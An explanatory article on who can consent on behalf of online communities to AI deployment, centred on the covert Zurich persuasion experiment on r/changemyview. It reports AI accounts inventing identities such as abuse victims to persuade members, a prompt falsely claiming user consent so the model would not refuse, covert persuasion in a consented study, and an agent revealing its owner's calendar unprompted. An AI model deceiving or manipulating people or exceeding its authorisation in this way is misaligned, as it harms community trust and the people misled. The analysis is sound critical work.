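# Who can consent on behalf of an online community to AI deployment within it

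## What are an online community, an AI deployment and consent?

An online community is a group of people who interact repeatedly in a shared online space with its own norms. Examples include a subreddit (a topic forum on the site Reddit), a Discord chat server and the volunteers who write a wiki. AI systems now post replies, summarise threads, remove spam and translate what members write in these communities, and AI companies train new models on members' posts. The deployer is whoever puts an AI system to work in a community, and may be a researcher, a company, the platform itself, a moderator or an ordinary member.

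Many of these deployments attract no comment. Others have caused outrage, most famously a secret experiment in which university researchers ran AI accounts that posed as people on the forum r/changemyview. Critics objected that nobody on the forum had consented. But a forum with a million members cannot sign a consent form, and it is not obvious who could sign for it.

### The parties and what they control

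The platform owner is the company or foundation that runs the service. It controls the software, the accounts, the stored posts and the site-wide rules. Moderators, who are usually volunteers, run the individual communities. According to Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (Q3 2023)*, a filing under a California law on social media, the company enforces one Content Policy across the whole site, and the users who create and maintain each subreddit set and enforce its own rules.

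Those rules can be strict. On r/AskHistorians, where experts answer questions about history, moderators delete every answer that is not in-depth, including jokes and bare links. Gilbert (2026), who moderates there and studies online communities, explains in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* that the team does this partly to counteract Reddit's ranking system, which favours early posts over good ones. Moderators can remove posts that the system promotes, but they cannot change how it ranks them.

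Moderators also decide what members may do with AI, and their rules vary widely. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) sorted the rules of creative subreddits into four groups: outright bans, conditional allowances (one AI-generated post per user per week, for example), special rules for forums about AI art, and rules that do not mention AI. The subreddit r/aianimeart accepts only AI-generated images, which some other subreddits ban. On r/aiArt, members may not question whether an image came from an AI tool.

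Frequent contributors write much of what other people come to read. They control their own labour and can take it elsewhere, and on a wiki they often write the rules too. Occasional posters have less influence over the community. They can vote, leave, and edit or delete their own posts. Some post only once, to ask about a diagnosis or a divorce, and never read the rules.

Silent readers are numerous but control almost nothing. Reddit's *Letter to shareholders* (2026) reported an average of 126.8 million daily visitors in the first quarter of 2026, of whom 74.8 million (59 percent) were not logged in and so could neither post nor vote. This is at best a rough guide to the number of silent readers, because it includes anyone who opened a single page from a search engine and leaves out people who log in but never write. On its July 2026 earnings call, Reddit (2026) confirmed that it would stop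 reporting logged-in and logged-out visitors separately after the second quarter, as it had announced earlier in the year, so the figure will soon be permanently out of date. A few days later, *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that the site was restricting access for people who do not log in.

The last group is outsiders whose lives members discuss, such as the ex-husband in a post on a divorce forum or the patient in a nurse's story. They control nothing and usually do not know that the post exists.

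### Five kinds of deployment

Sorting deployments by what they do to members is useful because an AI system that is harmless in one role may need substantial justification in another.

An AI account can post as though it were a member of the community. Members have an interest in knowing whom they are talking to, and an account that hides that it is an AI prevents them from deciding whether to answer one. They also have an interest in sound advice. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) examined AI-written support in subreddits about recovery from opioid misuse. It warned moderators about replies that appear to follow a community's norms but put the person asking for help at risk. Among other measures, it proposes a label that discourages AI replies to posts asking for lived experience or medical expertise.

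Some of the harm affects people who never interact with a bot. Gilbert reports that members of r/AskHistorians increasingly accuse each other of being AI or of using it. The accused are often real people with expertise, and are disproportionately English learners or people with disabilities. Some of them withdraw from the community. Moderators sometimes make the same mistake, and have banned real people as bots. Secret AI posting can therefore harm even members who would be happy to talk to a bot.

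An AI feature that the platform owner adds to the software works differently. Reddit Answers, for example, responds to search queries with AI-written text drawn from members' posts. On the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, Reddit (2026) announced the feature's release in five more languages. Such a feature changes who reads members' posts, though it need not deceive anybody. A remark written for a few thousand people who know the forum's jargon may reach a stranger as advice, without the replies that corrected it. The community has an interest in whether posts keep their context, whether their writers get credit, and whether readers still visit the forum.

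An AI moderator decides which posts stay up. The simplest kind filters spam. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit reports more than 23M daily spam views*, reports that Reddit's updated AI systems prevent about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, and few members would object to that. Members have more reason to object when AI judges whether a post breaks their community's own rules. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) discusses giving a language model the text of the rules and letting it apply them, and objects that moderation has never been only the application of a text. Moderators argue over borderline cases, members appeal, and the same word can have different meanings in two communities. Members have an interest in a fair hearing as well as a correct result, and if a model takes over this work, they may lose their means of redress and their influence on how the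 rules develop.

AI can also edit or replace what members make. Machine translation is a mild case. Reddit offers its content in over 30 languages, according to the *Letter to shareholders*, so a reader may see sentences under a member's name that the member did not write and perhaps cannot check. It would be harsher for a wiki's owner to let a program overwrite help pages that volunteers have maintained for years. Wiki contributors have usually licensed anyone to rewrite their text, so they may have no legal complaint. They can still object that the pages are now wrong, or that they have lost the work they came to do.

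In the fifth kind of deployment, a company trains a model on the members' posts, either to produce a general chatbot or to imitate that community's norms. This leaves no trace in the forum. Gilbert notes that Reddit sells its data to OpenAI. The site holds more than 25 billion posts and comments, and in the *Letter to shareholders* its chief executive, Steve Huffman, compared its conversations to oil. Training affects members' privacy and their claim to a share of the value, and it also affects the outsiders in their stories. It is hard to undo, because deleting a post from the forum doesn't remove it from a model that has already learned from it.

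### What consent does and when it is valid

Most of what happens on a forum needs nobody's consent. Members can politely disagree with each other without asking first, for example. Consent matters when an act would otherwise wrong someone, because it makes the act permissible. Taking a neighbour's car is theft unless the neighbour agrees to lend it. *The Moral Magic of Consent* (Hurd, 2009), by the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, gave this power its usual name, "moral magic", and pointed out that people create and remove barriers to each other's conduct by a mere decision or a nod.

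Another legal philosopher, Dempsey, argues that valid consent creates an "exclusionary permission", which lets the other party set aside certain reasons against the act. When the other party acts on that permission, the act no longer wrongs the person who consented, but it may still wrong somebody else. For example, a woman can agree on her own behalf to let an AI system analyse her posts about her divorce, but her consent does not cover her ex-husband.

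The theory of consent is most developed in medical ethics, where writers list several conditions that an agreement must meet. Five of them matter for online communities.

- **Competence.** The person must be able to make the decision. A doctor can usually judge this in the room. A deployer on a forum often cannot tell whether an account belongs to a child, or to an adult in the middle of a crisis.
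- **Information.** The person must know what she is agreeing to. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* holds that competence and voluntariness are not enough without an understanding of what one authorises. Some philosophers ask for less. On their view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* reviews, a fair opportunity to understand will do, even if the person ignores it. Lies about relevant matters defeat consent on either view.
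- **Voluntariness.** Nobody may extract the agreement by a threat to make the person seriously worse off than she is or should be.
- **Specificity.** People consent to an act under a description. Agreeing that other members may read a post is not agreeing that a company may train a model on it.
- **Revocability.** The person can change her mind, and the permission then ends.

Each condition has its disputes. For example, a ticked box under a platform's terms of service looks like disclosure followed by agreement, but it is much stronger evidence that a user wanted to reach the next page than that she understood a clause about machine learning. Doctors have long relied on similar formalities. Another reference article, also called *Informed Consent*, lists disclosure and comprehension as separate elements and cites polls in which most American physicians took "informed consent" to mean a signed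 form or a disclosure. Many of the resulting agreements fell far short of meaningful consent.

It can also be hard to tell whether consent online is voluntary. Suppose a platform tells a member of ten years to accept new AI terms or lose her account. She can refuse, but she would lose friends and an archive of her own writing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which consent is involuntary if the offer unfairly reduces the options the person had, but not because of a lack of good alternatives alone. By that test, newcomers who read the same terms before joining have little basis for calling their consent involuntary. The existing member has a stronger case, but how strong depends on whether she was entitled to keep her account on the old terms.

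Whether someone can withdraw consent depends on what they agreed to. A patient or research participant can withdraw at any point, but someone who has signed a contract to sell a car cannot. It is an open question which of these an AI deployment resembles. An AI account in a support forum looks more like research, especially when researchers run it, while a licence to use old posts looks more like a sale, at least to the buyer.

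The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the need for demanding, formal consent grows with an intervention's risk, impact and controversy, and is greater when the person carrying it out has more conflicts of interest and less supervision. This seems true of forums too. A spam filter needs little or no consent from each member, but an undisclosed chatbot that counsels people recovering from addiction needs a great deal.

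### What consent is not

In ordinary talk about online communities, people use "the community is fine with it" for several different things.

Consent is different from preference. A member of a programming forum might say in a survey that she would welcome instant answers from a bot, but that doesn't give anyone permission to deploy one. She might also dislike a bot but agree to it because newcomers find it useful.

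Another is acquiescence, which means putting up with something. For example, when a platform adds AI summaries above every thread on a gardening forum, members may complain for a week and then keep posting. They may have come to accept the summaries, or they may have nowhere else to discuss gardening. Silence can amount to consent where a shared convention gives it that meaning. On a reading reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a patient who watches a nurse approach with a syringe and does not protest has tacitly agreed. Few forums have such a convention, and a notice that silence will count as a yes cannot bind members who never saw it.

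Consultation means asking for views without being bound by them. For example, the moderators of a video-game forum might open a thread about an AI moderator, read 400 mostly hostile comments, and switch the AI on anyway. They may have learned from the thread and improved the settings, but they cannot cite it as the members' agreement.

Community permission comes closest to consent. If a researcher asks the moderators of a forum for new parents to allow a clearly labelled chatbot there, and they agree, a body that acts for the community has given permission. That puts the researcher in a better position than one who never asked. But no individual parent has yet agreed to have the chatbot study her messages, and the moderators' permission does not replace that agreement. Philosophers disagree about whether a group can consent as a group, in a way that adds something to the separate agreements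 of its members.

Moderators' permission counts only if they have the standing to give it. The same is true of a platform's terms of service or a majority in a poll. A deployer who wants a community's agreement therefore has to ask who is entitled to give it and how anyone could know what the community wants. The people who reply to a consultation thread are likely to be those who already post a lot. An upvote may come from someone who didn't know that a machine wrote the reply, and most of Reddit's daily visitors in early 2026 were not logged in, so they couldn't vote.

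## What happened when AI was secretly deployed on the forum r/changemyview?

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview without telling the forum's members, its moderators or Reddit. The case is unusually well documented because the researchers' draft, the moderators' complaint and most of the AI comments are public.

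### How the experiment worked

The forum, which had about 3.8 million subscribers at the time, is for people who accept that they may be wrong about something. A member posts a view (for example, that teachers of scarce subjects should earn more), and every direct reply must challenge some part of it. If a reply makes the poster reconsider, the poster awards its writer a "delta" (∆), and members' delta totals appear beside their names. This is useful for studying persuasion because posters publicly record which arguments made them reconsider.

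According to the researchers' anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, a language model first screened out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. The software then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models that wrote the replies received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the community-aligned condition, the replies came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that had won deltas, to match the forum's style and unwritten norms.

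The system wrote sixteen candidate replies to each post. Another model compared them in a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay, typically around 15 minutes.

The instructions for guessing members' attributes included the claim that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data" and that the model therefore did not need to worry about ethics or privacy, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. No user had done either. The claim was probably meant to keep the model from refusing the task.

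According to the draft, posters awarded deltas to 18 percent of the personalised replies, 17 percent of the generic ones and 9 percent of the community-aligned ones, compared with about 3 percent of human replies. The personalised replies did better than 99 percent of the forum's regular commenters and 98 percent of its experts, meaning regulars who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

The gap between personalised and generic replies is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure (95 percent confidence intervals of 13 to 25 percent and 12 to 23 percent). The profiling, arguably the most intrusive part of the experiment, brought no measurable gain. The model trained to sound like the community did worst of the three.

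The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those that were later deleted, which left 478. If the users whose posts stayed up were also more willing to award deltas, the reported delta rates are too high. Users also award deltas publicly, in the middle of a conversation, and the researchers did not follow up to check whether anyone still held the new view a week later.

The draft adds that users never raised concerns that an AI had written the comments. However, Logan MacGregor, who later became a moderator, told the podcast Community Signal that he had identified one of the accounts as a bot while he was an ordinary member. He thought it was a foreign misinformation campaign and did not report it.

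### What the accounts wrote

The moderators' announcement to members, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists some of the accounts' invented identities: a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. An earlier news report, 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, found another account that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. In a thread about sexual violence against men, one account told a detailed first-person story of statutory rape at the age of 15.

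The draft says that a researcher reviewed all the comments to make sure that none was harmful or unethical. But the study plan, as quoted by Munger in *do not worry about ethical implications*, said only that the review would happen "before or shortly after" the comments were published. A member could therefore have read and answered a comment that no researcher had yet seen.

Invented identities were common in the AI comments. After the disclosure, Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments in it. They had a language model label each comment and checked samples of the labels by hand. Of the comments, 43 percent contained a first-person claim to an identity, 46 percent referred to some aspect of the other person's identity, and 67 percent did at least one of the two. Nearly two thirds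 appealed to personal experience, which a language model cannot have had. Only 4 percent claimed formal credentials.

The comments were also combative. The account disagreed with or corrected the other person in 93 percent of them, though 73 percent contained some agreement or concession. Three quarters cited outside sources, whereas earlier studies of human counter-arguments on the same forum found that most made no claim to authority. That comparison is only suggestive, because Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the AI comments with human replies in the same threads. The archive also doesn't show which condition produced each comment, so it can't be used to determine whether the false identities won extra deltas.

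Published counts of the comments differ. 404 Media's first story put the total posted by the accounts at "more than 1,700", and The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* put it at 1,783. Jaidka and Ahmed studied the 1,532 comments in the public archive. Nobody has published an explanation for the gap, but some comments may have disappeared with deleted threads or banned accounts before anyone could archive them. The draft covers only 1,061 posts, probably because the researchers wrote it while the experiment was running.

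The reported number of accounts also varies. According to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025), the researchers started with 34 accounts, but Reddit "shadow-banned" 21 of them in the first two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else. The other 13 continued. The archive contains comments from 33 accounts, so it must include comments that most members never saw.

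### Who claimed the authority to decide?

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. They said the university's ethics committee had approved the study, and they cited an approval number. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and apologised, but said the topic's "high societal importance" made the study crucial "even if it meant disobeying the rules".

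The committee's approval was weaker than this suggests. It reviewed the project in April 2024 as one of four related studies and called this one "exceptionally challenging". The university told 404 Media that the committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Taken literally, the last recommendation ruled out the experiment, because Reddit requires users to follow each forum's rules and r/changemyview banned undisclosed AI. But the committee's assessments are only recommendations, so the researchers could go ahead anyway. The moderators also say that the committee had authorised "values based arguments" and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

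The university later denied responsibility. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the experiment, and that none of its researchers or students were involved while it ran. This is hard to reconcile with the moderators' account that the study's principal investigator received a formal warning, unless the lead researcher and the principal investigator were different people.

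The moderators claimed the right to refuse. They told members that the researchers had not contacted them beforehand and that "if they had, we would have declined". One moderator told Retraction Watch, for *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, that the team was happy to give data and help to researchers, especially those who asked first, and pointed to a list of studies in which the forum had taken part. The moderator objected to this study because it manipulated members when it could have observed them. The bioethicist Samia Hurst supported the moderators' claim to a say, arguing in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that research in a community needs the consent of the community's authority. A survey of members and moderators has since gathered evidence on whether the members agreed with their moderators.

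Reddit asserted its own authority two days after the moderators went public. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", said it broke Reddit's user agreement as well as the forum's rules, and announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers. Reddit banned all the experiment's accounts. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* asked why Reddit had waited for the moderators to complain if it could detect the accounts during the study. Reddit's filters had caught most of them early on, but Lee said the company did not know they belonged to an experiment.

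Nobody asked the members whose posts the accounts answered, or the people who read the exchanges.

### The complaint and its outcome

The moderators decide by consensus, and MacGregor recalled that they took about a week to settle their response. They filed a complaint with the ethics committee and asked the university to:

- advise against publication and take whatever steps it could to prevent it;
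- review how the study had won approval and whether anyone had overseen it properly;
- apologise publicly to the forum's users;
- commit to stronger oversight of AI experiments on people;
- require researchers to get moderators' explicit permission before any study that actively interacts with users;
- provide any other relief that it thought appropriate.

The committee's chair replied that a careful investigation had taken place and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The committee had no legal power to stop publication. The university also did not think anyone should stop it, because the project yielded "important insights" and the risks, including trauma, were minimal. The chair also passed on the researchers' view that the bot had done "little harm".

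The moderators got less than they had requested on permission. The committee promised stricter scrutiny in future, "including coordination with communities prior to experimental studies". This may require only consultation, since a researcher could coordinate with moderators, hear them refuse and still proceed.

The moderators told members about the experiment on 26 April 2025. About 1,500 comments followed, and MacGregor described the main reaction as collective outrage. Within days the researchers decided not to publish, "of their own accord" according to the university's statement in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. They also made a full apology. MacGregor had wanted these two things most, but they came only after the story reached the press, and from the researchers rather than the university. The experiment was already over before the backlash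 began, although some later accounts imply that the backlash halted it.

The moderators kept the researchers' names secret, and many members objected. MacGregor defended the decision, saying he had removed a death threat from the thread. Unlike most of his team, he also thought the researchers had meant well. The researchers had answered the moderators' questions quickly and handed over the ethics documents and the list of accounts.

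When he spoke, he did not know whether the researchers would delete all the data they had collected, or whether the team could notify everyone who had talked to a bot. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the profiling of users but had not started a formal investigation, partly because it was unclear whether to investigate the university or individuals. No later result from her office, the university's internal inquiry or Reddit's legal demands has come to light.

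When the researchers closed public access to the draft, Retraction Watch linked to a copy, and scholars now cite it. The moderators had foreseen this. MacGregor explained that they worried publication in a prominent journal would make the forum "just another sandbox for researchers".

### Was secrecy necessary?

The researchers argued that if AI can change people's minds on a large scale, governments, companies and propagandists will use it to do so, and the public needs to know how well it works. In most earlier experiments, participants were paid to read arguments in artificial settings and knew they were in a study, whereas a manipulator would not warn people. The researchers argued that consent-based experiments lack "ecological validity", meaning that their results may not hold in ordinary life. They also thought the burden on the forum was small, because its members had asked for arguments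 against their views and the AI accounts posted 10 to 15 times a day in a forum that received about 7,000 posts daily.

Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that research of high social value can sometimes justify deception, though informed consent remains central to research ethics.

The defence is weakest in its estimate of harm, which considers comments one at a time. A single false story among thousands of posts may upset nobody, but once members learn that some personal stories were fabricated, they have reason to doubt all the others, including true ones from abuse survivors. Gilbert, the moderator of r/AskHistorians, asked in the Retraction Watch report whether r/changemyview could still serve its mission if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people. The r/changemyview moderators similarly wrote that community-level experiments "impact communities,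 not just individuals".

Social importance can justify proceeding without consent only if no acceptable design would answer the research question. The moderators thought an acceptable design already existed. OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview, without posting to the forum, so no member faced an unannounced bot. But this is a poor example of consent. Whatever OpenAI's data deal with Reddit allowed, neither Retraction Watch nor the moderators' announcement mentions anyone asking the people who wrote the posts. The moderators approved of the design only in hindsight and in comparison with the secret experiment. The design is also scientifically limited. An archive can supply posts to answer and human replies to compete with, but the original poster can't read the new reply and award it a delta. It also can't show whether members would spot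 an AI account in a live argument.

A much larger study has since tested covert persuasion on people who had agreed to take part. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited registered voters in three American states to use a custom-built chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the participant's view on universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone) whenever the topic fitted naturally into a conversation. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group also used an unmodified chatbot, then had a single openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

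The eight-week stealth treatment shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Four in ten people in the stealth group never encountered the topic. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment, the effect was about 1 percentage point for the stealth treatment and 21 for the open conversation.

Every participant had given informed consent, and two university ethics boards had judged the study exempt from full review. Participants knew from the consent form that they might be exposed to persuasive information, but they did not know its subject or timing, or that the chatbot had been instructed to argue against their views. This shows that researchers can obtain consent while concealing parts of an experiment, which the researchers in Zurich had treated as nearly impossible.

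However, the participants knew that they were in a study, which Velez and colleagues list among the reasons a determined company might achieve more than they did. The participants also knew that they were talking to an AI, so the study could not have measured what happens when an AI passes for a fellow member, or how discovering the AI affects a community's trust.

The large gap between the study's two results supports the Zurich researchers' claim that artificial settings can badly mislead. But the study also suggests that r/changemyview is an odd place to learn about everyday manipulation. People post there to hear counter-arguments, so their situation is closer to the study's open conversation than to its hidden one. High delta rates on the forum are therefore weak evidence of how easily AI could sway people who had not asked for a debate.

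The third design involved a community with its own gatekeepers. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, built a system that carries out machine-learning research and writes papers about it. To test whether the papers would pass peer review, they submitted three to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers who could pick out the AI papers might have judged them differently, so this test also needed some concealment.

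Lu and colleagues first obtained permission from the conference's leadership, the workshop's organisers and their university's ethics board. The reviewers were told that a few submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones, and could opt out of reviewing any paper that might be AI-generated. The team had decided in advance to withdraw all three papers whatever the result. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold for the workshop, which accepted 70 percent of its submissions.

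Here the people in charge of the space agreed explicitly, but reviewers only had the chance to opt out, which is weaker than asking each of them to agree. The paper mentions no agreement from the people who wrote the other 40 submissions. Because reviewers were warned, the design also could not measure how an AI-written paper fares with reviewers who suspect nothing. Reviewers who know that some papers are AI-written may read all of them with more suspicion, and those who opt out may differ from those who stay.

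None of the three alternatives could have entirely replaced the Zurich experiment, because only the Zurich design could measure how often unsuspecting people on a live forum award deltas to an AI they take for a person. The experiment measured this imperfectly, since more than half the posts dropped out of the analysis and, as some members pointed out, the researchers could not be sure that the accounts they were arguing with belonged to people.

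The researchers could have kept the experiment secret from members without the rest of its design. They could have told the models not to claim personal experiences, and the generic replies show that they did not need to profile anyone. They could also have asked the moderators for permission in private, which would have kept members just as unaware without affecting the measurement. The moderators would have refused, but that was a reason to look for a willing forum or accept a less perfect design.

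## Is each member's own consent enough?

The main reason to doubt that individual consent is enough is that it is hard to do anything to one member of a forum without affecting others. The Zurich researchers could have written to each person whose post they planned to answer and replied only to those who agreed. Other people would still have read the AI comments, and some might have shared true stories with an account whose own stories were made up.

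### When one person's yes exposes another

In *When One Affects Many*, an essay for the Mozilla Foundation, Anouk Ruhaak points out that people who share their genetic data also reveal facts about their relatives, including some not yet born. Ruhaak then imagines a group of people with the same type of cancer who would like to help researchers but worry about the data reaching employers. If half of them share their records, outsiders can infer a good deal about the other half. Because each patient's decision affects the others, Ruhaak suggests that they decide together.

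On forums, too, one member's consent can expose information about others. Suppose a member of a forum for a rare illness lets an AI company analyse all her posts. They quote other members' replies, mention their hospitals and thank one of them for advice on hiding symptoms from a manager. Even if those members delete their own posts, hers will still describe them.

A post can expose someone without mentioning him. Lovato, Allard and colleagues (2020), in *Limits of Individual Consent and Models of Distributed Consent*, cite an estimate that a person's social ties provide about 95 percent of the achievable accuracy in predictions about him, without any of his own data. They conclude that if personal data is spread across people, consent should be too.

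Their proposal, distributed consent, lets people make their own agreement depend on what their contacts have agreed to. On an imagined social network, each user picks a privacy level:

- Level 0 users share their posts with all their contacts and are open to data collection by outside apps.
- Level 1 users share with all their contacts but block the apps.
- Level 2 users share only with contacts at level 1 or higher.
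- In general, level N users share only with contacts at level N−1 or higher.

Data from a level 2 user must therefore pass through at least one other person before it reaches anyone at level 0. An observer who controls some level 0 accounts and sees only what those accounts' contacts share with them will never see a level 2 user, but one who can also infer facts about the contacts' contacts might.

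Lovato and colleagues simulated this stronger observer on Facebook friendship networks from 95 American colleges, recorded in 2005. They assumed that two thirds of users stay at level 0 and the rest choose level 1 or 2. Under the default settings, an observer with 1 percent of the level 0 accounts could see 90 to 100 percent of all users. A few level 2 users made little difference, but the observed share began to fall sharply once about one user in five chose level 2. When the entire remaining third chose it, close to half of all accounts escaped observation. Some of these belonged to people who had never changed their settings but whose contacts no longer exposed them. Lovato and colleagues call this "herd privacy". It was weak against a strong observer, because one exposed contact is enough to expose a user.

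The protection disappeared when people used two platforms and chose their settings separately on each. It began to return only when about 90 percent of the level 2 users kept that setting on both platforms.

The simulation assigned privacy levels at random and assumed that everyone shares similar amounts of data, so the exact thresholds mean little. Applying it to online communities is a bigger problem, because Facebook users have lists of contacts and can cut people off, whereas anyone can read a post on a public subreddit. Conditional sharing might work on a closed Discord server. Members of an open forum could still agree on the condition that the others do, but someone would have to ask the others whether they agree.

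### Presence and processing in a group chat

Asking everyone is easy in a small chat, but *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes how things can go wrong even there. Borges, an engineer, built an AI agent called Liv on Anthropic's model Claude and gave it an avatar, a phone number and a lasting memory. He added it to nine WhatsApp and Signal groups with 15 to 20 of his friends. He asked each member by name in one group, but simply introduced Liv in others.

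One friend posted a photo of her baby and was hurt when Liv did not react. The friend had agreed to have Liv in the chat, but nobody had told her that the system processed every message and image and could store them in files that only Borges controlled. Borges and Gill conclude that agreeing to an agent's presence is different from agreeing to let it process what people say. They think members pictured something like a private conversation with ChatGPT, where any memory belongs to the person using it.

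Information also leaked in the other direction. When a friend suggested lunch on a Friday, Liv told the group that Borges's only commitment that day was a family call at 11 pm. He had given the agent access to his calendar but had not authorised it to tell his friends what was in it.

The study itself had the same gap, since the original consent covered the interviews but not the use of about 16,000 chat messages as research data. Before submitting the paper, Borges and Gill went back to the 13 people whose messages they had used, and all agreed. The baby's mother approved the passages about her after reading them in her first language. This shows that getting specific consent from each person is practical with 13 people, though they gave it after their messages had been used, and to a friend they may have found it awkward to refuse.

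The evidence comes from one man's friends and doesn't include people who refused to join a group with the agent. Borges coded it alone and sells a product based on Liv. The distinction still holds, because a single case is enough to show that someone can accept an agent's company without knowing what it stores.

Members cannot decide individually whether Liv is present, because the agent is either in the chat for all eight of them or for none. They could more easily make separate choices about processing, because a builder could program the agent to ignore one member's messages, although it would still see the replies to them.

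### Harms that no single member can agree to

Other harms fall on the community as a whole. *PeerPen* (2026) studied an AI writing assistant for people who answer posts in mental health forums. One participant feared that people would wonder whether anyone had read their posts. The paper points out that this could happen even if every assisted reply were good, because the possibility of AI makes people doubt replies that humans wrote.

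Participants were only predicting this, but some related evidence exists. On r/RealOrAI, a subreddit where members judge whether pictures and videos are AI-generated, the crowd was right 72.3 percent of the time on posts whose answer the poster knew. According to *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), accuracy fell over the study period as members grew more inclined to suspect AI. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) found that many users of the video app Sora doubted that other commenters were real. Both communities focus on AI media, so their members may be unusually suspicious, but Gilbert also saw false accusations spread on r/AskHistorians, a history subreddit.

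A member who agrees to talk to bots cannot agree to this loss on behalf of everyone else. Joseph Raz's account of collective rights, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* sets out, offers a way to describe what the others have lost. On this account, people hold a right collectively when their shared interest in a public good is strong enough to impose a duty on someone else, but no single person's interest is. One pedestrian's wish for safe walkways does not oblige a city to build them, but the shared interest of all its pedestrians might. Similarly, one member's wish to talk only to people may be too weak to oblige a company to keep its bots off a large forum, while the members' shared interest may be strong enough.

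Denise Réaume, a legal theorist, adds that some goods exist only when people enjoy them together. Friendship and a good party are examples, whereas each person can breathe clean air alone. Frank conversation among people who trust each other is closer to a party than to clean air. If the members have a joint right to it, one of them cannot give it up for the rest, just as one of two joint owners cannot give away the whole house.

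### Why not ask everyone?

A deployer could try to get every member's agreement. If each of n members agrees independently with probability p, all of them agree with probability pⁿ. When each member is 99 percent likely to agree, the chance that all agree is about 37 percent for 100 members and about one in 23,000 for 1,000 members. The forum r/changemyview had 3.8 million members. For a forum that size to have an even chance of unanimous agreement, each member's chance of refusing would have to be about one in 5.5 million.

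Members read the same arguments and share some values, so their answers are not independent, and unanimity is more likely than the formula implies. If all members always gave the same answer, the chance of unanimous consent would be 99 percent in a community of any size. But almost any change to a large forum annoys somebody, and many account holders have left and will never reply. Requiring unanimity would in practice forbid every deployment, including a spam filter. It would also let one member block a filter that 999 others wanted.

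Small groups can do better than individual consent by negotiating together. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on shared privacy preferences in which participants reached agreement in 97.5 percent of scenarios, in just over three minutes on average. For larger populations, the paper proposes that a randomly selected panel decide for everyone. Critics deny that letting some people decide for others is consent at all.

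### The case against collective consent

The most obvious objection to group consent is that a group cannot waive a member's rights. If 90 percent of the members of an addiction forum vote to let a company build psychological profiles of everyone, the other 10 percent have not agreed to be profiled.

This is correct, and a defender of collective consent can accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ideas of a group right. In the first, the group has its own moral standing, so its interests can compete with those of its members. In the second, which is Raz's, the members hold the right jointly. *Group rights and shared interests* notes that a jointly held right can be held only against outsiders and gives the group no power to restrict its own members. The members of the addiction forum can therefore jointly keep a company out or let it in, but their vote does not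 give the company access to an individual member's psychology. The line between insiders and outsiders is less clear when the deployer is a member, as Borges was.

A second objection is that "collective consent" is authority rather than consent. Consent of the relevant kind "releases people from duties" (*Consent*, Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). A member who voted against a bot and must now live with it has not released anyone from a duty. She is like a citizen who must obey a law she opposed. That may be fair, but calling it her consent hides the need to explain why the majority may bind her.

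The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that tennis clubs and churches make decisions that bind their members all the time, and that such authority is most worrying in groups that people cannot easily leave. Someone who joins a club knowing how it makes decisions has agreed at least to that procedure. Few forum members have done the same, because few forums had a procedure for decisions about AI when they joined. The objection to the word "consent" is therefore usually correct. "Community permission" is more accurate, because it leaves open whether the people who gave it were entitled to.

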